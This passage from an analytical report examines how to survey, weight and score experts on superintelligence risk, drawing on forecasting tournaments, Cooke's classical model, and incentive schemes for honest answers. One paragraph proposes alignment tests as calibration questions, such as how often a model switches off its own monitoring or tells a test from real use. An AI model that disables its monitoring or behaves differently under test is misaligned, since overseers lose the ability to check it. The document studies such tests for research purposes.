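Later publications have mostly revisited these two groups. The tournament and the paired debates both appeared in journals in 2025, the debates as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on questions that had come due by mid-2025, which gave neither side a reason to defer to the other.

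LEAP is better placed to show whether events change minds, because it questions its members repeatedly. But the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the May and June 2026 round does not compare members' estimates with their earlier ones, so it can't show whether the past year's incidents and gains in capability changed anyone's mind. The round also closed on 10 June, two days before the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

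In their 2026 answers, experts and superforecasters were close together on smaller disasters. The median expert put a 62% chance on AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

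In their written reasons, panel members used Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model to support opposite forecasts. Those who expected early government restrictions took it as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict, while those who expected later restrictions argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves.

To find out whether an incident has changed minds, the institute would need to ask the same people the same question before and after it, and publish how many raised their estimates and how many lowered them. It should also ask them again how likely they think rapid progress is, because an incident could raise that estimate without changing anyone's answers to LEAP's conditional questions.

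### Putting the example survey through a debate

The organisers of the example survey could randomly draw 60 of the 2,160 people who agreed and 60 of the 240 who disagreed, to avoid choosing the most extreme. They could then pair people from opposite sides for two months to examine one written safety method. Everyone would state in advance which findings would change their answer. Another 60 from each side would answer twice without debating, so that the organisers could subtract the effect of the news from any change in the pairs' answers.

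Suppose the news has no effect, 45 of the 60 dissenters come to accept the method, and three of the 60 supporters turn against it. If the other respondents would have reacted the same way, 95% of the 2,160 supporters and 75% of the 240 dissenters would accept the method, which is 2,232 people, or 93%. That is only slightly above the original 90%, but it is much better evidence, because three-quarters of the dissenters in the debate gave up their objections after testing them against someone who disagreed.

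The debate might also uncover a flaw that only the dissenters knew about. If 45 of the 60 supporters changed their minds and no dissenter did, the same calculation would put support at 540 people, or 22.5%. The original poll would have shown 90% agreement in either case.

Even if hardly anyone changed their minds, the organisers would know more than they did from the initial split in opinion. A dissenter in a one-off survey may have misread the question or never heard the case for the method. If she can state that case to her opponent's satisfaction and still thinks the method will fail, the organisers can no longer discount her view on those grounds.

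Such a debate might go better than the institute's, which covered everything that could happen by 2100, because a written safety method has steps that people can test. The row on a theoretical solution to alignment gives some encouragement. If experts chosen by the concerned participants agreed that such a solution should work, those participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, a large drop that still leaves one chance in 50.

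## Weighting experts by accuracy when the technology does not exist

When experts are still divided after two months of argument, the organisers could give more weight to those who have been right before. Scientists have used Roger Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their performance, to estimate volcanic hazards, the burden of food-borne disease and sea-level rise. To use it for superintelligence, the organisers would need calibration questions that show who is good at judging a machine nobody has built.

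### How ten answers become a weight

Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The three values divide the possible answers into four bands. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the highest.

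The statistical accuracy score compares these percentages with what happened. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. If N is the number of questions, pₖ the share of truths that the expert promised for band k, and sₖ the share that fell there, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ⁄ pₖ),

adding over the four bands and counting an empty band as zero. T is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The score, C, is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

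Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, the truth falls five times in each middle band and never in an outer band. Each middle band contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5 ⁄ 0.45), or 0.053, so T is 20 × 0.105, or 2.1, and the score is about 0.55. For the second expert, the truth falls 3, 2, 2 and 3 times across the four bands. Six of the ten true values fall outside the ranges she expected to contain nine in ten, and her score is about 0.002.

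| Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | T | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

The first row is the best possible result with ten questions. It is better than the second row, where the expert's ranges contained every answer, because a 90% range should sometimes miss. The ranges of the expert in the last row also contained every answer, but her middle value was too low all ten times.

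An expert could score well on accuracy with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of that interval covered by an expert's band k, the information score is the average over all questions of

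Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ⁄ rₖ).

Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 as her three values scores 0.55 on that question. One who gives 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15, roughly twice as much.

An expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy score times her information score, C × I, if C reaches a cut-off, and is zero otherwise. Suppose the first expert typically gave the wider kind of range and the second gave the narrower kind. The first expert's product would be 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, and the second's would be 0.002 × 1.15, or about 0.002. The first would have more than 99% of the weight, and any cut-off above 0.002 would reduce the second's weight to zero.

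Cooke's theory requires some positive cut-off, partly so that experts cannot gain by misreporting, but it does not determine how high the cut-off should be. Analysts usually try each possible level, score the resulting combined forecast on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the level with the best score. They then use the resulting weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the question that matters.

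Luck strongly affects these weights. If perfectly calibrated experts answered many independent questions, chance alone would spread their accuracy scores evenly between 0 and 1. In about one in ten pairs of these experts, one would score more than ten times as high as the other.

### Do the weights improve on a plain average?

The main evidence for performance weighting comes from Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of four to 21 experts. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33, but this is a weak test because it used the same questions that had set the weights.

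The answers to the questions a panel is convened to address rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the calibration questions. They set the weights with 80% of these questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The typical advantage was a factor of 1.44, down from 3.36 on the questions used to set the weights.

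The advantage of performance weighting came entirely from narrower ranges. On the test questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the information of the equally weighted ones but only about three-quarters of their statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, because experts' accuracy scores often differ by several orders of magnitude. The trade-off may suit an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall, but a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence might prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the truth.

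Nine years earlier, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) how the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. He compared equal weighting to an index fund that star stock-pickers never beat.

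Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing a question favours the experts who got it wrong. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four-fifths of the weight. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests this forecast against the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%, so the combined forecast does worse than it should on every toss.

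Cooke's own test avoided this by dividing the questions of 13 larger studies into halves and using each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.005. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each panel supplied two of them. Performance weights won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. Still, his criticism of Clemen's test is right, and his result is better evidence than nine out of 14.

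Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of an older set of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used accuracy times information, the same product that sets the weights. Cooke answers that weights built from a score need not do best on that score, and he gives a case where they did not. Results on other measures are mixed. Colson and Cooke cite a study in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, though these reuse the same modest stock of questions. Cooke mentions an earlier experiment that found no significant difference in how close the medians came to the truth.

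*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), however, cites three studies as evidence that equal weights do about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse. Colson and Cooke object that the software behind two of those studies gives results that don't match the standard program's. Cooke invented the method, so he is not a neutral judge, but his data are public and another team wrote the code for the 2017 analysis. Performance weights probably have a moderate advantage when analysts can find calibration questions that resemble the real one.

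### Reputation is a poor shortcut

Organisers without good calibration questions might weight experts by seniority or fame instead. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether status predicts performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, quarantine and related fields. Participants rated how well they and the others would do, then estimated the answers to five to ten factual questions.

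The experts agreed closely about who was good, with a correlation of 0.85 between their ratings of themselves and the ratings they got from others, even though some had met only through one-minute introductions. But status had little to do with accuracy. The correlation between status and size of error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round of answers and from −0.47 to 0.12 after discussion, where a negative figure means that better-regarded people were closer to the truth. None was statistically significant.

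The workshops were small, so Burgman and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and the correlation in one workshop of that size fell just short. Status may help a little, since a later study of 76 participants, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that people who had published in the field were somewhat better calibrated, though it found no clear difference in performance by title, age or employer.

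Each workshop's average answer did about as well as its most highly regarded member's, or better. An organiser who gave a Turing Award winner ten votes would therefore need evidence that winners make better forecasts of this kind, and research on other sciences gives little reason to expect that they do.

### Ice sheets in the year 2300

Scientists have applied the classical model to forecasts that extend beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 specialists at workshops in the United States and Britain. The specialists answered 16 calibration questions and estimated how much melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

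Accuracy scores ranged from 0.52 to about one in 70 million, while information scores differed by less than a factor of three. The expert with the most informative answers had an accuracy score of 0.000007 and got no weight. The best-scoring cut-off would have kept only two experts, but Bamber and colleagues wanted wider representation and set it at 0.01, which kept eight. The top two still had 58% of the weight. Overall, the weights were about as concentrated as an equal split among five experts.

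Excluding the low scorers mattered more than the exact weights given to the eight remaining experts, which hardly changed the results. For a world 5°C warmer, the performance-weighted median for 2100 was 43 centimetres on top of the 2000 to 2010 trend, with a 5% to 95% range of −1 to 170. Weighting the same eight experts equally gave a median of 46 centimetres and a range of −1 to 179. For 2300, the median was 202 centimetres with performance weights and 214 with equal weights.

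Nobody can yet tell which of these figures is closer to the truth. Colson and Cooke tested 33 studies, including an earlier panel on ice sheets. In that panel, performance weights did better on the questions used to set them, but equal weights did better on the other questions. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that it can be hard to calibrate experts against known data when they are assessing poorly understood processes that no one has observed. This is probably harder still for superintelligence, which does not exist yet, than for ice sheets, which scientists can drill into and photograph from space.

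### Four substitutes for the missing question

Calibration questions need known answers, and none exist for superintelligence because nobody has built a superintelligent system. The organisers want to measure how well experts can tell whether a safety method will hold against a system more capable than the people who designed the method. Every question with a known answer tests a different skill, so the organisers have to judge how well that skill predicts the one they want to measure.

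**Forecasts of AI benchmarks** are plentiful and can be checked within months. An expert might give her 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for the best AI score on each of ten tests of mathematics, programming and science at the end of next year. Her accuracy would indicate how well she understands the pace of AI progress, which matters for predicting when superintelligence will arrive but much less for judging whether it will be safe.

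Benchmark scores also tend to rise together. If a new training method lifts all ten above what the field expected, an expert with sensible ranges may find that all ten results fall between her 50% and 95% values. She would then get the worst score in the table above, 0.001, because one surprise was counted ten times. The standard score assumes that the questions are independent. In Calleo's simulations of correlated questions, it rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Adding more benchmarks helps only up to a point, because if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set is worth no more than about 15 independent questions. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but they depend on an estimate of how strongly the questions are correlated.

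Questions about incidents are closer to the subject, since they concern harm or attempts to prevent it. But serious incidents are rare, and the answer can depend on details of wording. LEAP's question about government restrictions covered only a system's initial release. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models did not count because the models had already been released. A panellist who had expected a government to intervene that month would have received no credit.

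The results of alignment tests are probably the best substitute. Suppose a developer is about to give a new model 200 chances to switch off its own monitoring. Experts first estimate how many times it will do so, and the developer has the answer a week later. Experts who do well at this understand something about how training shapes a model's behaviour. They may still have no insight into a system that can tell a test from real use, or whose plans the testers cannot follow.

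Organisers could at least check whether experts' accuracy carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. They would set the experts' weights using questions about one generation of models and test them on questions about the next, instead of splitting the questions at random as Colson and Cooke did. If the weights lost their advantage after a single generation, nobody should rely on them for superintelligence. If they kept it over four or five generations, that would be somewhat encouraging, though the step to superintelligence is much larger than the step between generations.

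Experts can be tested on questions with settled answers about past technologies, such as how many serious faults engineers found in a reactor design during its first ten years. The results show whether a person knows the limits of her own knowledge, which is useful in any field, but not whether she knows anything about AI. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that when Cooke and a colleague compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students, the teachers had significantly better accuracy and information scores on technical questions. Performance on this kind of test therefore depends partly on the subject, and a good record on reactors may not extend to neural networks. The questions are also limited to technologies that people survived.

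### What the forecasters of 2022 got wrong

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament now have a short track record, because 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
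|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel, LEAP, is also substantially underestimating progress.

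An organiser could use the four questions in the table to weight the experts and superforecasters by accuracy. If the four results were independent, multiplying a group's probabilities together gives the chance it assigned to all four outcomes. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Weighting these 65 to 1 gives a combined estimate of about 3.0%, while weighting them equally gives 1.7%.

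But the tournament also had questions on climate technology, where both groups predicted faster progress than occurred. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters' general doubt about fast change made them more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions, so the choice of calibration questions would have determined which group scored better.

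The institute also divided the individual participants into quarters by their accuracy on the short-term questions and compared each quarter's views on risks up to 2100, including extinction. The correlations between accuracy and views of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This could mean that skill in short-term forecasting has no bearing on the larger question, or that 38 questions were too few, or too unlike the larger question, to reveal a link. On many questions, people could also score well by expecting nothing to happen. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. A forecaster who habitually predicts no change will look excellent until something changes abruptly, and the arrival of superintelligence would be a very abrupt change.

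The next large set of forecasts can be scored in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would strongly favour the experts, but it would provide little evidence about whether their extinction estimates were right.

### Estimates for narrower risks

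Researchers can test experts more directly on harms that already occur. In its mid-2026 round, LEAP asked experts to forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI would report. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double those in 2022. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in 2031.

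These forecasts suit the classical model well because they are amounts with ranges and an official body publishes the answers. But they are conditional on how fast the technology progresses, and nobody will know until 2030 which scenario was true. A panellist who said $25 billion for slow progress and $31 billion for rapid progress therefore can't be scored properly when the 2026 figure appears. Asking for an unconditional forecast as well would solve this.

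SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to measure AI risk, has tried to link test results to damage. In a 2025 pilot study, its researchers had experts use results from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. This approach is attractive because it breaks a vague danger into steps. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a certain kind of company, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a yearly loss of $20 million. If experts think that a model able to solve the harder benchmark tasks would raise the success rate to 5%, the expected loss rises to $50 million. Security firms could later compare each number with real attacks to find out which experts had judged that step well.

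Such work could supply calibration questions about harm as well as capability, but only where there are enough ordinary incidents to compare the estimates with. The later steps in the chain leading to permanent loss of control over a superintelligence have never happened, and estimating fraud losses very well does not show that an expert is skilled at judging those steps.

### Equal weights or imperfect ones

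The case for weighting experts equally is strong when the calibration questions are very different from the real one. The organisers can't say which questions are relevant without taking a side, as the tournament's AI and climate questions show. Equal weighting also benefits from having many forecasters. The median of all the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

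Performance weights tend to reduce the number of experts who influence the result. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the optimised combination coincided with the best single expert. One person's forecast may be excellent, but it would be strange to call it a scientific consensus. And if accuracy on the available questions is unrelated to people's views of extinction, as in the tournament, weighting by accuracy will make the combined estimate depend on fewer people without moving it in any particular direction.

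Equal weighting also has a drawback, because many experts are badly calibrated. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individuals in those 33 studies were statistically accurate. Suppose a researcher puts the risk from a safety method at one in a million, but when she predicts the results of alignment tests, six in ten fall outside her 90% ranges. Her near-certainty deserves less trust, even though the tests concern weaker systems. The same is true of someone with a similar record who is sure of disaster. A poor record on these imperfect questions can reveal overconfidence, but it doesn't show who is right about the risk.

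It may also make sense to weight experts by accuracy on only some parts of a question. The draft of the example survey has separate questions on whether a developer would follow every step of a safety method and how dangerous the system would be if it did. Companies have kept or broken many public commitments, so relevant calibration questions exist for the first part. Suppose respondents on average give a 70% chance that the developer follows the method, but those with the best record of predicting companies' conduct give 40%. If the risk is 0.1% when the developer follows the method and 20% when it doesn't, the overall risk is about 6% with equal weights and 12% with the better forecasters' figure. No one has a relevant record on the second part, so the organisers should keep the weights equal there.

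For the consensus condition, calibration questions may be most useful for comparing agreement across accuracy groups, rather than for weighting answers. The organisers of the example survey could have all 2,400 respondents forecast a set of alignment tests, sort them into four groups of 600 by accuracy, and report agreement in each. The overall 90% might consist of 97%, 94%, 91% and 78%, with the lowest agreement in the most accurate group. The margin of error for that group would be about three percentage points, so chance would not explain the difference. Readers would then know that the people who best understood existing models were the most doubtful, which a single average would hide. If agreement were close to 90% in all four groups, critics could no longer attribute the result to respondents who judge today's systems poorly.

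## Guarding against strategic and expressive answers

Sorting or weighting experts by accuracy is useful only if they report what they believe. ESPAI respondents have little reason to misreport their beliefs, because journalists and campaigners quote the results but no law depends on them. A survey that could end a ban on superintelligence by certifying scientific consensus would give every respondent a small say in the decision. Some might then answer strategically, choosing answers for their effect on the result. Others might answer expressively, to show loyalty, alarm or disapproval rather than to report a belief.

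### Sixty changed answers

Suppose a government has promised to end the ban if at least 90% of respondents agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. In the example survey, 2,160 of 2,400 agree, which is exactly 90%, so the ban ends. But suppose 60 of those 2,160 want the ban to stay even though they believe safe development is possible. They may expect companies to skip the safe method, or fear what a few owners would do with so much power. If they answer "no", agreement falls to 2,100 of 2,400, or 87.5%, and the ban stays.

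People who would gain from ending the ban could do the reverse. Suppose only 2,100 respondents sincerely agree, and 60 of the 300 doubters own shares in AI companies or think that new medicines would be worth the risk. If those 60 answer "yes", agreement rises from 87.5% to 90% and the ban ends.

Each group needs 60 people, which is 2.8% of the 2,160 who agree in the first case but 20% of the 300 who disagree in the second. A high bar therefore makes it easier to block a finding of consensus than to fake one. A government might accept this if it considers a wrongly lifted ban much worse than a wrongly kept one. The organisers should still publish how many answers would have to change to reverse the verdict. In the original survey, which only just reaches the bar, that number is one. If 2,300 people had agreed, it would be 141.

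A single respondent will rarely decide the result, but the stakes could still make lying worthwhile. Suppose an employee thinks the number of other respondents who agree is equally likely to be anything from 1,920 to 2,399, which gives her answer a one in 480 chance of deciding the result. If ending the ban would add $1 million to the value of her shares, a false "yes" is worth about $2,000 to her on average, or 40 times what AI Impacts paid its respondents. Somebody who believes ending the ban would endanger billions of people has an even stronger motive to answer "no".

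### Averages, medians and the bar

The organisers could make exaggeration less effective by combining the answers with the median instead of the mean. Suppose 100 experts estimate the risk of catastrophe, with 55 saying 2%, 35 saying 20% and 10 saying 40%. The mean is 12.1% and the median is 2%. If ten of the experts who believe 20% say 90% instead, the mean rises to 19.1%, but the median stays at 2% because those ten were already above it.

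The economist Hervé Moulin published the general result in 1980. He assumed that voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite outcome on a line and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. If each voter names one point and the median becomes the outcome, nobody can gain by naming a false one. A voter whose favourite is 20% when the median is 2% changes nothing by saying 90%, and naming a point below 2% can only move the outcome further from her favourite. Moulin also showed that any rule that has this property, treats voters alike and uses only their favourites is equivalent to taking the median of the voters' answers and some fixed answers that the organisers add in advance.

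The 90% bar is one of these rules. At least 90 of 100 experts put the risk below some limit exactly when the 90th-lowest estimate is below it. If the organisers added ten answers of 0% and 89 answers of 100% to the experts' own, the median would be that 90th-lowest estimate. So the bar has the same protection as the median, although far fewer people can change the result when it is close.

Under Moulin's theorem, experts have a reason to report their favourite outcome honestly, but this protection extends to their beliefs only if they want the published figure to match them. An expert who believes the figure is 2% but wants the ban to stay would like the published figure to be as high as possible. In the example, if ten of the 55 experts at 2% said 90%, the median would rise from 2% to 20%. When the result can only keep the ban or end it, a respondent does best by giving the answer that supports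 the outcome she prefers. The organisers would then learn how many experts want the ban to end rather than how many think superintelligence is safe.

### Answers that signal loyalty

People who know that their answers will change nothing may still use them to show which side they are on. Most of the evidence comes from Americans answering questions about politics. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) reports a survey of 1,388 adults just after Donald Trump took office, when his press secretary was claiming a record crowd. Half of the sample saw unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Trump's inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and had to say which showed more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of nonvoters.

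Poor eyesight or carelessness should have affected all three groups about equally, so about 12% of Trump voters probably gave an answer they could see was false. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the test more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller.

Few political questions have such an obvious answer, so other researchers pay people to be correct and see whether the parties' answers move closer together. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), and *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review by Malka and Adelman, gives the details. In the first experiment, Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions differed by an average of 11.8% of the scale. The gap was 5.3% among people who could earn entries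 in a draw for a $200 gift certificate by answering correctly. An appeal to be accurate, without payment, had no significant effect. In the second experiment, the gap fell from 14.5% to 5.8% when people were paid for correct answers, and to 2.8% when they were also paid for admitting they did not know.

Malka and Adelman are not convinced that insincerity explains the difference. The unpaid group in the second experiment had no "don't know" option, so people who were unsure may have honestly guessed in their party's favour. In the paid group, "don't know" counted as the middle of the scale, which narrowed the gap even if no one in the unpaid group had lied. Payment also did not make the answers more accurate, and the parties differed only mildly on the topics covered, such as the cost of government debt.

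Payment has usually had less effect on fiercer disputes. In one later experiment that Malka and Adelman describe, partisan gaps mostly ranged from 30 to 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by about a third. In another, on the causes and dangers of COVID-19, payment did not reduce them. A third team found that payment did not narrow the gap between the parties' predictions of confirmed cases, and that mobile phone location data showed less social distancing in Republican-voting counties. The review concludes that the evidence for insincerity on divisive questions is "limited and ambiguous".

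By contrast, *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026), a preliminary paper on a newer experiment, found that paying for accuracy cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation expectations by about 70% around the 2024 US presidential election. Insincerity evidently varies a great deal by subject, so a figure from one topic cannot be used to correct answers on another.

Nobody appears to have run such a test on AI researchers. They are not divided into two parties, and a professional reputation for careful judgment may discourage false answers. But some of them identify strongly with AI safety or with faster progress, and a survey that could end a ban would deepen that division. Even a small share of insincere answers would matter, since changing 2.5% of the answers reversed the example survey's result.

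A large survey may encourage expressive answers more than a small panel does. In an experiment that Malka and Adelman summarise, people could earn money for correct answers to political questions. Some answered alone, while others voted and were paid only if the majority was right. The parties' answers differed by about 5 percentage points among people who answered alone and about 13 among those who voted. A researcher who is one of 2,400 respondents is in much the same position as those voters, because her answer is unlikely to change the result. On a panel of ten her answer would matter more, so she would be less tempted to answer expressively but more tempted to answer strategically.

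The easiest precaution is to let respondents state their allegiance before they reach the safety question. The organisers could ask whether the ban should end and whether the respondent trusts AI companies. Otherwise, respondents may use the safety question to express those views, just as a diner who hated the food may give the waiter a low rating if the restaurant asks only about service. In an experiment on how attractive people found members of the other party, a similar precaution halved the bias among Democrats, while Republicans had shown no bias to begin with. The precaution is therefore worth trying, but it doesn't stop respondents from lying to influence the verdict.

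### Payment when no outcome can be scored

Forecasting tournaments discourage dishonesty by scoring forecasts. With a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster expects the best score when she reports her real probability. If she believes a catastrophe has a 10% chance, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying 10%, 0.10 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

That advantage disappears when some outcomes cannot be scored. If the ban stays, nobody builds superintelligence and the organisers never learn what would have happened. If it ends and humanity dies out, nobody is left to score the forecast or be paid for it. The organisers can be sure of scoring the expert only if superintelligence arrives and things go well, in which case her penalty is the square of the probability she gave for extinction. Her best answer is then 0%, whatever she believes, so the scoring rule would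 pay experts to say that superintelligence is safe.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes one way to score experts when the outcome itself is missing. Experts forecast something observable that stands in for the consequences of each option, so their scores don't depend on which option the decision-maker chooses. For superintelligence, they might forecast how a safety method will perform on next year's models. But results from weaker models are an uncertain guide to how the method would work on a superintelligence. An expert could also forecast those results honestly and then misreport what she thinks they imply. Partisans did something similar in some of the experiments that Malka and Adelman review, accepting unwelcome figures and then disputing their credibility.

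In a decision market, traders forecast what would follow from each option, the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel all bets on the other options. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that someone with no stake in the decision can profit from causing a bad one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a company choosing between solar and wind power, which applies equally well to a ban.

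Suppose the market forecasts a 10% chance of a serious AI accident within five years if the ban ends and 20% if it stays, and the government will choose the option with the lower forecast. The last trader agrees with the 20% but knows that the true risk of ending the ban is 40%. If she honestly corrects the 10% to 40%, the ban stays, the organisers cancel the bets on ending it, and she earns nothing for her knowledge. If she also raises the forecast for keeping the ban to 90%, the government ends it, which doubles the risk of an accident from 20% to 40%. The bets on keeping the ban are then cancelled, so her false forecast is never scored, and she can expect to profit from her correction to the other one.

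Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The government would have to choose at random, perhaps with a 99% chance of following the forecasts and a 1% chance of doing the opposite. No government should accept even a 1% chance of allowing a system that its experts have called lethal. The proof also assumes that experts care only about their scores. For experts who prefer one decision, Chen and colleagues cite work by Craig Boutilier in which the decision-maker compensates them for whatever they lose if the other decision is made. It is hard to see how anyone could compensate a researcher for what she regards as a one-in-ten chance of being killed.

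### Scoring answers against other answers

Some payment schemes don't need a known outcome because they compare respondents with one another. In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, in which people answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer. An answer scores higher the more its actual share exceeds its predicted share. The score is ln(x ⁄ y), where x is the share of respondents who gave the answer and y is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

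The idea is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A researcher who doubts that a safety method works will usually expect doubt to be more common than her colleagues expect. She therefore expects "no" to be surprisingly common and thinks she will score best by giving that answer.

This reasoning requires a large group, respondents who care only about their scores, and a common prior, meaning everyone would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. The persuasion tournament suggests that the last condition fails for AI risk, since superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments for months and barely changed their forecasts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that a related scheme, a prediction market that settles its own bets without observing an outcome, also needs a common prior to produce truthful answers.

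An organised group could raise its scores by lying. Suppose 10% of respondents would sincerely say "no", and the average prediction is also 10%, but 240 of the 2,160 supporters secretly agree to say "no" as well. The share saying "no" is now 20%, twice the prediction. Each "no" scores ln(0.2 ⁄ 0.1), or 0.69, and each "yes" scores ln(0.8 ⁄ 0.9), or −0.12. The group blocks the consensus and also gets the higher score, which is meant to reward honesty.

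Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, pays forecasters for predicting the answers of another group of skilled forecasters. If the other group tries to be accurate, the best way to predict its answers is often to work out the truth. But the method has a serious fault as a measure of consensus, because it can reward dissenters for hiding their views. A researcher who has found a flaw that others have missed might put the risk at 40% but expect the other group's median to be 3%. She earns most by answering 3%. If every dissenter does the same, the results will show close agreement only because of the payments. Organisers could still use the method for a separate question about what other experts believe, as long as those answers never replace respondents' own estimates.

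### Shares, salaries and signatures

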